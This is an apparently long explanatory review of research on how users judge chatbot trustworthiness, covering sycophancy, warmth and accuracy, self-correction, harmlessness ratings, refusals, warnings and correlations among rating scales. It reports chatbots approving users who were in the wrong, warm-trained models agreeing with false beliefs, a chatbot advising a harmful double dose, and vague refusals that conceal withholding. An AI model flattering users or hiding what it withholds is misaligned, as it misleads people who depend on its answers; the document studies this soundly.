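More detail usually makes an answer longer. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues analysed, length had a larger coefficient than the number of citations.

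Length can be weak evidence of accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that error rates fell by 0.32 percentage points for every extra 100 characters. At that rate, an answer 1,000 characters longer would be about 3 percentage points less likely to be wrong.

But a longer answer has more places for a mistake. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with five claims is entirely correct about 90% of the time, while one with 20 claims is entirely correct about 67% of the time. A longer answer to the son's question could be more likely to give the right dose and also more likely to contain at least one mistake.

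### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them, such as endorsing a false claim or approving of whatever a user has done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

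Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

People in the live chats rated the sycophantic chatbot higher on seven-point scales, by 0.46 points for response quality, 0.43 for performance trust (trust in its competence) and 0.45 for moral trust (trust in its integrity). They rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also rated themselves 25% higher on having been in the right and 10% lower on willingness to apologise or make amends.

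Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A chatbot can therefore get high ratings for integrity by repeating the user's own view, which is a problem for anyone who uses those ratings to judge it.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The higher trust in the sycophantic chatbot may therefore partly reflect dislike of being criticised. No one independent judged who was right in the live chats, and some participants may have deserved the chatbot's support. In the imagined conflicts, where the forum's readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, approval still raised ratings of quality and both kinds of trust.

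*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to a more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of the option they already favoured, while talking to an ordinary chatbot made them less certain by about the same amount (coefficients of 0.066 and −0.065).

Agreement can be good evidence if it is independent. If the son had worked out a dose of 8 mg and a pharmacist reached the same figure without knowing his, he would have good reason to be more confident. A chatbot's agreement would give him no such reason if he had told it his figure and it would have agreed just as readily with 4 mg.

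### Warmth and accuracy

People often find agreement warm, but a reply can disagree in a friendly tone. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, half the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone alone had no significant effect on rated quality, trust or willingness to use the chatbot again. Approval raised moral trust less when the reply was warm, but this was the only significant effect of tone, and it was only just significant.

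Warmth can still affect users indirectly, because training a chatbot to be warmer can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses with more empathy, informality and validation but preserve their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

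The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. On plain questions, the warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical ones. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above that average.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and was 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. The son risks getting the same kind of response if he is worried about his mother and mentions that he thinks 8 mg sounds right.

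The warm style itself probably caused the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same responses, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also gave somewhat shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only slightly, to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the extra errors.

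Instructing models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training them to be warm. The models in the study, which included GPT-4o, are older than today's leading ones, and companies may have since found ways to make chatbots warm without this loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't measure whether users trusted the warm models more. But their findings and those of Cheng and colleagues together suggest that the main danger of a warm chatbot is that it agrees with users who are wrong, rather than its friendly tone. Training for warmth can make this agreement more likely, and users trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them.

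### Admitting a mistake

A chatbot that takes back a claim shows that it was wrong, but also that it can correct itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people talked to Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favourite food. Drew then told them something false about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Later in the session, participants got a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

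All three corrections worked about equally well. Belief in the false statement fell by 2.79 points on a seven-point scale after Drew corrected itself, 3.00 after Dr. Kerry's correction and 2.61 after the web page's. But participants rated Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected itself (5.59 out of 7) than when the correction came from Dr. Kerry (4.79) or the web page (4.76), with a *d* of about 0.6 for both comparisons. Ratings of Drew's expertise showed almost the same pattern.

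Sen and Lee had planned both Drew's mistake and its correction, but many participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. Some also thought Drew had learned from its mistake, and one said that it "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". When Dr. Kerry made the correction instead, Drew's earlier friendliness could count against it. One participant felt that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

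Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. But Drew made a mistake in every group, so the experiment can't show whether trust was undamaged or just fell less. The statistical tests also cover only 102 of the 120 participants, and each person saw only one mistake. A chatbot that often corrected itself would give users good reason to doubt its first answers.

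Whether a self-correction deserves trust depends on why the chatbot made it. If the son's chatbot halved the dose after rechecking the guideline, he would be right to think more highly of it. If it changed the dose only because he objected, that would be sycophancy, and the new dose could be worse than the old one.

### Are these cues superficial?

Gulati and Oliver note that operators of factory automation receive training and see how well a machine performs over time. In their view, chatbot users go by surface features instead. The experiments on assertiveness and sycophancy support this view, since people overlooked more errors in confident answers and gave higher ratings to chatbots that took their side.

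But some qualities of wording do improve an answer. If the chatbot had told the son to "adjust the dose according to renal function", it would have been accurate, but he wouldn't have known how much to give. Caution can also prevent harm when the content is wrong. A warning such as "I'm not sure of this dose, so check it with a pharmacist before you give it" could have stopped the overdose even with the wrong number in the answer. Users therefore have good reason to give higher ratings to clear and suitably cautious answers. Hosking and colleagues likewise favour "humble" models, whose answers people rate as good but not very assertive.

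Users are mistaken to treat these merits as evidence that the content is correct. Clarity can even make a wrong answer more dangerous, because clear instructions are easier to follow. A useful test is whether the wording would have been different if the answer had been wrong. Chatbots sometimes hedge more when they are wrong, but their sentences are usually just as smooth.

Users can't apply the test well unless they find out which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered several questions with an AI assistant, which then argued for a wrong answer to the last one. They agreed with it 29% of the time. The assistant's earlier helpfulness affected their reliance on it only if they had received feedback on the earlier questions. The son may get no feedback on the dose until his mother becomes ill.

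## Harmlessness, fairness and privacy

The chatbot that recommended the double dose was polite and told the son to check with his mother's doctor. Nothing in the answer would offend or alarm him, so he might give it the highest rating for harmlessness, even though following it could kill his mother.

### What "harmless" can mean

Users who call an answer harmless may be thinking of its content, its advice or their privacy. *Harmless content* contains no insults, threats or instructions for hurting people. *Harmless advice* doesn't injure anyone who follows it. *Privacy* depends on whether the company behind the chatbot misuses what users type. The son received an answer with harmless content but harmful advice. He can't tell from the answer whether his privacy is protected, because it would look the same if the company sold his mother's diagnosis to an advertiser.

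*Perceived fairness* is a user's judgement of whether a chatbot treats people and opinions even-handedly. It is separate from judgements of harmlessness and privacy, since a chatbot could be polite, careful and discreet but still give fuller answers in English than in Hindi.

### How users rate chatbots' safety

In December 2024, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 Americans for *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*. Participants rated how likely chatbots were to produce various harmful outputs, and how much they agreed with statements about fairness and trust. The researchers used factor analysis to group the ratings.

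| Group of ratings | Average (1–5) | Meaning of a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or threatening language | 1.69 | Very likely |
| Discrimination | 2.16 | Very likely |
| Unhelpful or false output | 2.86 | Very likely |
| Fair and honest output | 3.40 | Strongly agree |
| Politeness | 3.88 | Strongly agree |

Participants thought offensive language was unlikely and were more concerned about false or unhelpful output. The group of ratings for false or unhelpful output included an item about real-world harm from incorrect information on subjects such as medicine and law, so ratings of dangerous advice correlated more with ratings of misinformation than with ratings of insults and threats.

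Participants also rated statements about whether using chatbots could have negative consequences. The average was 2.80, where 5 would mean no worry at all. So people can think a chatbot is unlikely to insult them and still worry about the consequences of using it.

A high score for "fair and honest output" doesn't necessarily mean that people think chatbots treat everyone equally, because the scale includes statements that chatbots' outputs are accurate and their explanations thorough. The politeness score comes from only two items, with an alpha of 0.64. None of the risk items concerned what companies do with users' data.

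Tolsdorf and colleagues also sorted participants into three groups by their pattern of ratings. In the group that saw the least risk, about two thirds used chatbots more than once a week, compared with 41% of the most sceptical group. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) similarly found that regular users had 3.27 to 4.54 times the odds of trusting information from language models, depending on the subject. Experience may reassure people, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more.

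### What users complain about

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, examined unsolicited complaints drawn from 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. A language model sorted the problems into seven categories, and its choices matched the researchers' for 87% of a sample of 200.

Safety accounted for 6.39% of all reported risks, fairness for 4.52% and privacy for 3.85%. Reliability problems, such as invented facts, made up 61.3% of the reports for the average chatbot. More than half of the forums were devoted to AI, so the figures mostly reflect enthusiasts' concerns.

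Users can report only the harm they notice, so the low share for safety doesn't show that harmful advice is rare. One user complained that ChatGPT had suggested turning off a browser security protection across a whole website without mentioning the danger. This user knew enough to object, but a beginner might have followed the advice and reported nothing.

Whether an answer is offensive also depends on the reader. A user with cancer was hurt by an answer that seemed to suggest a better diet and more exercise could have prevented it. Someone without cancer might have read the same words as ordinary health advice.

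The privacy complaints were often about settings and company policies rather than the chatbots' answers. One Gemini user said that opting out of training on their chats meant losing their chat history, which made the product nearly unusable. Someone who read only Gemini's answers would have no reason to mark it down for this.

### Harm that one answer doesn't show

Ratings of harmlessness tend to bunch near the top of the scale because most answers contain nothing alarming. Suppose one answer in 50 gives a dangerous dose, and users notice the danger in one in ten of these. If they give the answers they notice a rating of 1 out of 7 and all the others a 7, the chatbot's average is 6.988. A chatbot that gave twice as many dangerous doses would average 6.976, and no ordinary survey could detect the difference.

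Some training helps people notice harmful advice, but not reliably. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. The son has less training than they do, and the answer he received includes a reminder to see a doctor, which makes it look safer.

Even an expert can't see some kinds of unfairness in a single answer. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers looked for other traits that appeared at least twice as often as usual. Twelve of the models disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. A single story about a Jewish banker may contain nothing objectionable,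 so someone who read only that story couldn't detect the pattern.

Le Jeune and colleagues then asked 247 people in the UK whether these associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. Each person rated 50 of the 1,580 associations from 1 to 5, and the 23 models rated all of them. The average human and model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62. Models rated stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful.

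These gaps were only about 0.1 to 0.3 points, but they matter because developers often use models to check other models' output. The human ratings aren't a universal standard, since about 90% of the raters were white and all lived in one country. The raters also had an easier task than chatbot users do, because the researchers stated each association outright, while a user would have to notice it across many conversations.

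### Hearing that a chatbot is biased

Users who can't see bias in an answer may rely on what others say about the chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their economic beliefs with ChatGPT, which argued against it. Each belief was one that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth.

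Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a 0-to-4 scale, compared with 1.20 points for people who saw no message. Their general trust in chatbots was also slightly lower (*d* = −0.10).

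ChatGPT had the same instructions in both groups, so the message probably caused the difference. People who had read it wrote and argued more. If the economists are right, suspicion of bias made participants less willing to accept a correct answer.

Without such a message, users may see little bias. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), 9.9% of people who used a voting-advice chatbot thought it portrayed some parties somewhat more positively, and 1.6% thought it portrayed some much more positively. The chatbot may well have been balanced, but someone who reads only one description of a party could miss a slant because they have nothing to compare it with. Slanted wording can still affect trust. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to a model's instructions can make its stance more neutral, and that more users trust the neutral version.

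### Refusals

A refusal is the most visible sign that a chatbot is designed to avoid harm. Users can see it as responsible or evasive, depending partly on whether they recognize the danger in answering.

When the danger is obvious, refusing can make a machine seem more trustworthy. In *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), people rated robots' responses to risky requests, such as a supervisor's order to lift a crate loaded beyond the robot's rated capacity. The robot could obey, refuse and express concern, or refuse and offer a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly. People rated refusals that offered an alternative as the safest and most trustworthy, and refusals that expressed concern as the most empathic. People may judge chatbots differently, because the danger in a question about medicine, for example, is rarely as obvious.

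People in one experiment preferred chatbot responses that gave them what they had asked for. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to judge eight responses each. Participants imagined having an innocent or a malicious reason for each request, such as wanting classic jokes to put in a light-hearted book or to turn into insults.

The chatbot either answered fully, refused flatly, refused with a reason, suggested a safer topic or gave only vague, general information. Participants rated full answers highest for helpfulness and satisfaction, even when they were imagining a malicious motive for asking. Flat refusals got the lowest ratings, and vague answers lowered ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Giving a reason for a refusal improved ratings of transparency the most.

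Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answers, which they call *partial compliance*, but a serious drawback is that they don't disclose that the chatbot is holding anything back. If the son asked for a dose and got a general paragraph about kidneys, he might think the chatbot had misunderstood and ask again. "I can't give you a dose, but a pharmacist can" would be more useful and more honest. The researchers measured helpfulness, satisfaction and similar reactions, so the ratings don't show which response participants would trust.

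Some users dislike disguised refusals. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user found plain refusals shaming but still preferred them to softer ones, which she called "camouflage", because with a plain refusal she could at least tell what was happening.

Refusals can also make users worry about privacy. Another interviewee mentioned to the chatbot that alcohol affected him more as he aged, and it told him to see a doctor. He no longer felt it was on his side and wondered what would happen to the information he had shared. *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, a 2025 paper, argues that abrupt refusals can cause psychological harm, especially to people in severe distress.

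Opinions of a refusal can improve with time. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had done the right thing. The 53 people in their survey rated the long-term effects of refusals higher than the short-term ones (4.07 against 3.49 on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful). Professionals rated refusals higher than users did (4.07 against 3.64). The examples came mainly from news reports and Reddit posts about bad experiences, so typical refusals might get better ratings.

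The reason a chatbot gives for refusing a request may affect whether the user feels accused. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found that most models usually gave ethical reasons for refusing. A user with an innocent purpose could take "that would be wrong" as an accusation, whereas "my rules don't allow it" puts the responsibility on the company. No users took part in the study, so it doesn't show how people react to either reason.

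Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used real conversations to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The comparison is possible because models' answers vary at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 datasets that gave precise estimates, a refusal lowered the rate of further messages by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

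A user who leaves a conversation after a refusal hasn't necessarily lost trust, because she may accept the refusal. She may also stay to argue if she thinks it absurd. In one dataset, refusals seemed to increase the number of further messages, though the estimate was very imprecise. Kireyev attributes the increase to persistent users trying the same request again.

### Warnings

A warning lets a chatbot answer a question and still show caution. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* tested whether detailed warnings work better than the usual short disclaimer. All 500 participants viewed sample health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only a generic disclaimer, while the others first read a series of cards about the risks of language models.

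The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information (*d* = −0.45), and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. But the cards didn't make participants more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. This is a problem for the son, who needs to know whether to doubt this particular dose. The effect on trust might be smaller in ordinary use, because participants had to spend at least five seconds on each card and answer questions about it.

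Warnings can lower trust in a chatbot without much reducing its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot. Labels that disclosed its sycophancy slightly lowered trust in its morals (*d* of −0.16 to −0.18) and its performance (−0.11). The labels had little effect on how far people followed its advice, and people felt just as understood with the labels as without them.

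A disclaimer can even make a chatbot seem more trustworthy. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people and found that some took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. They may be right about the company's honesty, but a disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't help users tell whether a particular answer is correct.

### Is harmlessness part of trustworthiness?

Harmlessness is arguably part of trustworthiness because people take risks when they trust an answer. Any flaw in the chatbot's answer could hurt the son's mother, and an answer that could kill her isn't worth depending on. He also depends on the company to protect what he has typed about her. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes this broad view in its risk framework, which Li, Ma and colleagues used to sort the Reddit complaints. The framework lists safety, fairness and privacy, alongside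 reliability, among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

On the opposing view, a chatbot must be harmless before anyone uses it, however good it is in other ways. A poisoner could rely on accurate instructions for making poison, which is why a chatbot shouldn't provide them. Averaging harmlessness with other ratings can also hide a serious failure, since high scores for accuracy and explanation quality would offset a very low score for harmlessness.

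Some evidence suggests that users judge harm and trust separately. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred full answers even when they imagined wanting to misuse them. In Tolsdorf and colleagues' survey, 42 people saw more risk in chatbots than the 44 most confident users, but their trust ratings were not significantly lower. These groups may have been too small to reveal a real difference. Across the whole sample, people who saw more risk tended to report less trust.

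Judging harmlessness separately from trustworthiness works best for harmful content, because that content often hurts people other than the person who asked for it. It doesn't work for harmful advice. The son can't establish that the dose is safe before deciding whether to trust the answer, because he needs the answer to tell him whether the dose is safe. Privacy also matters to trustworthiness, but it affects whether users can trust the company rather than the answer.

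Unfairness can make a chatbot less reliable for its users, or it can harm other people instead. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women, women have less reason to depend on it. If it keeps making Jewish characters bankers, a user may still get a good story, but the stereotype harms other people.

Researchers therefore need to ask about these harms separately. If the son rates his answer 7 out of 7 for harmlessness, he may mean only that it was polite.

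## Why ratings of different qualities rise and fall together

If the son rates his answer 7 out of 7 for accuracy, harmlessness and explanation quality, he may have judged each quality separately, or he may have given the same overall opinion three times. In the second case, his harmlessness rating adds little to his accuracy rating. To find out how separate such judgements are, researchers ask many people to rate several qualities and calculate how closely the ratings correlate.

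### Eight ratings of a familiar chatbot

Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, surveyed 752 people in the UK between March and August 2025 about the language model they used most. The researchers kept only people who used the model almost daily or relied on it heavily, so the results may not hold for occasional users.

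Their questionnaire, the PT-LLM-8, has one item for each of eight dimensions of trustworthiness. Seven come from TrustLLM, a framework for testing models. The researchers replaced its eighth dimension, "machine ethics", with compliance with the law, because they couldn't word a question about machine ethics that users could answer reliably. Each item began "I trust my primary LLM will", and participants rated it from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

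| What people trust the model to do | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Provide accurate and reliable information | 7.07 | 1.84 |
| Handle personal data securely | 5.93 | 2.68 |
| Give unbiased and fair responses | 6.78 | 2.35 |
| Avoid harmful or dangerous content | 7.50 | 2.16 |
| Perform well across topics | 7.95 | 1.72 |
| Explain clearly how it generates responses | 7.30 | 2.10 |
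| Use feedback to address errors and biases | 7.22 | 2.20 |
| Comply with laws and regulations | 7.65 | 2.02 |

Participants did distinguish between the qualities, since they rated data handling about two points lower than performance across topics. But two ratings can rise and fall together even when one is consistently lower.

Ratings of accuracy correlated moderately with ratings of harmlessness (0.50) and clear explanations (0.53). Ratings of harmlessness and clear explanations also correlated moderately with each other (0.48). Squaring 0.50 gives 25%, so accuracy ratings left three quarters of the variation in harmlessness ratings unexplained.

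Yankouskaya and colleagues found that accuracy correlated most with fairness (0.67) and data security (0.66). The three pairs among accuracy, harmlessness and explanations all had correlations below 0.55, the average across all 28 pairs of items. These results contradict the researchers' description of those three items as the most closely associated.

Participants' ratings of accuracy correlated more strongly with their ratings of data security than with their ratings of explanations. This is odd, because users can read an explanation but can't tell from a chatbot's answers how the company stores personal data. Participants probably rated what they couldn't observe based on their general opinion of the chatbot or its maker.

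The explanation item also differs from the explanation quality users normally encounter, because it measures whether the model explains how it generates its responses, not whether it gives good reasons for what it says. The son could find the point about weak kidneys clear and still not know how the chatbot arrived at 8 mg.

### One factor behind eight ratings

A *general factor* is a single underlying variable that statistically accounts for most of the correlation among several ratings. Yankouskaya and colleagues randomly split their sample into two groups of 376 and looked for a general factor in one group. A single weighted sum of the eight ratings captured 64.3% of their variation, and the next best sum captured 8.4%. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire measures essentially one thing, and tested this on the other group.

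If one factor produces all the correlations, the correlation between any two items should equal the product of their loadings (how closely each item follows the factor). In the second group, the loadings were 0.746 for accuracy, 0.651 for harmlessness and 0.685 for explanations.

| Pair of items | Product of loadings | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.746 × 0.651 = 0.49 | 0.50 |
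| Accuracy and explanations | 0.746 × 0.685 = 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Harmlessness and explanations | 0.651 × 0.685 = 0.45 | 0.48 |

The match is close, especially given that the observed correlations use ranks and come from all 752 people. A single general opinion is enough to explain the correlations among these three qualities.

The loadings don't fully account for the correlations in some of the other pairs. They predict a correlation of 0.50 between accuracy and data security, but the observed correlation is 0.66. For explanations and the use of feedback, they predict 0.44, compared with an observed 0.60.

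The researchers' final model also includes three *residual correlations*, each of which lets two items vary together for some reason other than the general factor. This is why the model has 17 degrees of freedom, rather than the 20 of a plain one-factor model with eight items. The researchers don't say which pairs of items these are.

Even with these additions, the model fitted imperfectly. The *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA) measures how badly a model fits the data, adjusted for the model's complexity. Zero is a perfect fit, and the PT-LLM-8 model scored 0.09, above the conventional limit of 0.08. Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that the RMSEA overstates misfit in small models. They simulated 2,000 datasets in which their model was exactly right, and about 95% of the values fell between 0.05 and 0.08, so chance alone would rarely produce a value as high as 0.09. Other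 measures of fit were good. Together, these results suggest that the eight ratings mostly, but not entirely, reflect one general opinion.

One way to check for a special link between two qualities is a *partial correlation*, which estimates how they would correlate among people who gave the same rating for a third. For accuracy (A) and harmlessness (H), with explanations (E) held constant, the formula is

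partial correlation = (r_AH − r_AE × r_HE) / √((1 − r_AE²) × (1 − r_HE²))

which gives (0.502 − 0.531 × 0.475) / √((1 − 0.531²) × (1 − 0.475²)), or about 0.33.

So among people who thought equally well of their chatbot's explanations, those who thought it more accurate still tended to think it less harmful. This pattern doesn't require a direct link between accuracy and harmlessness, because putting the one-factor model's predicted correlations into the same formula also gives 0.33. A rating of explanations measures someone's general opinion imperfectly, so holding it constant removes only part of that opinion's influence.

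A general factor also does not explain where users' overall opinion came from. The same one-factor result could come from an excellent chatbot, users' trusting personalities or a repetitive questionnaire.

### Comparing people and comparing answers

Each participant in the PT-LLM-8 study rated one chatbot once. The correlations therefore show that people who consider their chatbot accurate also tend to consider it harmless, but not whether individual answers that seem accurate also seem harmless.

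The invented ratings below show how much these two findings can differ. Three people rate the same four answers from 0 to 10. The accuracy rating comes before each slash and the harmlessness rating after it.

| Person | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| Ben | 4 / 4 | 4 / 6 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
| Chloe | 7 / 7 | 7 / 9 | 9 / 7 | 9 / 9 | 8 / 8 |

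Chloe trusts chatbots more than Ana does and rates everything higher, so the three people's average ratings for accuracy and harmlessness have a correlation of 1. But within each person's ratings, the correlation is 0. For example, Ana thinks answers 3 and 4 are more accurate than answers 1 and 2, but on average no less harmful. A researcher who pooled all 12 pairs of ratings would get a correlation of 0.81 and might wrongly conclude that people find an answer less harmful when they find it more accurate.

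Two large collections of ratings compare answers, though the raters were paid annotators with written guidelines rather than users. For *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators rated 37,120 answers from an Nvidia model. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators rated 21,362 answers, mostly from newer models, with at least three people rating each answer. Both used a 0-to-4 scale. The models are obsolete, but the ratings still show how judgements of separate qualities relate.

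| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, 2023 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence (consistency and clarity) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Differences between annotators can't easily explain the strong link between helpfulness and correctness, particularly in 2024, when several annotators judged each answer. The link comes partly from how correctness is defined. The 2023 paper defines it as including all the relevant facts without errors, and an answer that leaves out relevant facts or contains errors is rarely much help.

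Coherence mattered less than its correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness suggests. In 2023, correctness alone accounted for 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (0.8525 squared), and adding the other three qualities, including coherence, raised that only to 73.0%. Coherent answers got higher helpfulness ratings largely because annotators also considered them correct.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower correlation for coherence in 2024 to better models. Average coherence had reached 3.64 out of 4, and a quality that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in another. The researchers think correctness became more important because it was the main remaining difference between answers. Their methods probably contributed too, since combining several people's ratings removes some random error, which strengthens correlations. They also discarded about 10% of the answers because annotators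 disagreed too much about how helpful they were.

Neither collection can show whether answers that seem accurate also seem harmless, because annotators didn't rate harmlessness. The HelpSteer2 guidelines also required them to flag unsafe content.

In more recent ratings from ordinary users, different qualities correlated more strongly across models' averages than across individual conversations. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) collected 776 ratings of ten-minute spoken conversations with seven AI models. Ratings of quality, effectiveness and satisfaction correlated at 0.77 to 0.79 across individual conversations, and at about 0.95 to 0.99 across the seven models' average ratings. Each average covered roughly 110 people, so differences in how generously people rated and how well their conversations happened to go mostly cancelled out. Because each person had only one conversation,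 the data can't show how one person's ratings would vary between conversations.

Some studies pool all their ratings. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), for example, analysed 874 individual ratings and found that overall quality correlated at 0.66 with how interesting a response was and at 0.50 with how natural it sounded. As in the invented table, these correlations mix differences between raters with differences between responses.

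### Four explanations

At least four things could make ratings of accuracy, harmlessness and explanation quality rise and fall together. The conditions that would weaken the correlation are different for each one.

| Explanation | Why the ratings go together | What should weaken the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire wording | Similar questions invite similar numbers | Asking about each quality in different words and at different times |
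| Disposition to trust | Some people rate everything higher | Comparing answers that the same person rated |
| Qualities that really occur together | Good chatbots are good in several ways | Choosing answers that are good in one way and bad in another |
| Halo effect | One overall impression colours every rating | Having separate people rate each quality, without seeing the others |

These explanations are compatible, so the question is how much each contributes.

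### Questionnaire wording

The PT-LLM-8 opened with the question "To what extent do you trust your primary LLM?" and then repeated the phrase "I trust my primary LLM will" eight times. A participant who had just thought of her overall trust as an 8 could easily give the same number to data security or legal compliance, which she may never have considered before. Yankouskaya and colleagues also wanted to measure perceived trustworthiness separately from trust, but the wording undermines that purpose because every item is about what people trust the model to do.

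All eight items were favourable to the model, so people who tend to agree with statements or pick high numbers would rate the model highly on all of them. If such habits accounted for a quarter of the variation in each rating, two otherwise unrelated qualities would have a correlation of 0.25, half the correlation between accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers mention response style as a possible source of bias but didn't measure it.

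The order of the items may have had a small effect on the correlations. Items next to each other in the published list have an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the other pairs. If participants saw the items in that order, some may have repeated the number they had just given. The difference could also arise because neighbouring items are more alike.

Ratings also rise and fall together when the items are worded differently. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants rated how well five descriptions fitted a language model: competence, reliability, likability, helpfulness and whether they would use it again. The researchers averaged the five ratings because they had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, which implies an average correlation of about 0.70. Repetition of the phrase "I trust" can't explain that correlation, but participants gave all the ratings on the same scale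 at the end of the same session, which might have contributed to it.

In Tolsdorf and colleagues' survey, by contrast, the ratings fell into several groups. Participants may really have distinguished harms from merits. But the survey asked about the two in different formats, which may have separated the ratings, since question wording can create false differences as well as false similarities.

### A general disposition to trust

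People who are generally readier to trust, a trait Mayer and colleagues call *propensity to trust*, would rate a chatbot higher on every quality. In the PT-LLM-8 study, people gave higher total scores if they were more agreeable, more conscientious or more confident of succeeding at what they tried. Extraverts gave slightly lower scores. But the seven traits in the analysis together explained only 10.4% of the variation in scores.

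That figure probably understates the role of personality, because the test had only two questions for each of the five main traits and measured some traits unreliably. The two agreeableness questions, for example, had an alpha of 0.41. One of them asked whether the person "is generally trusting", so some link with trust in a chatbot is to be expected.

People's ratings of their chatbot's usefulness explained more of the variation in scores. A separate analysis used ratings of how much the chatbot helped in personal life and at work, the person's skill with it, and how often they used it. Together, these explained 24.3% of the variation. People may have trusted the chatbot because its answers were useful, or those who trusted it may have been more likely to call its answers useful.

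In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) randomly assigned 150 Americans to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which reduced the role of people's choice of product. Seven ratings of how participants perceived the model correlated with one another at 0.78 on average, but the researchers detected no difference between the three products. The correlation therefore came mainly from differences between people or between their conversations. Because each participant had only one conversation, the researchers can't tell which.

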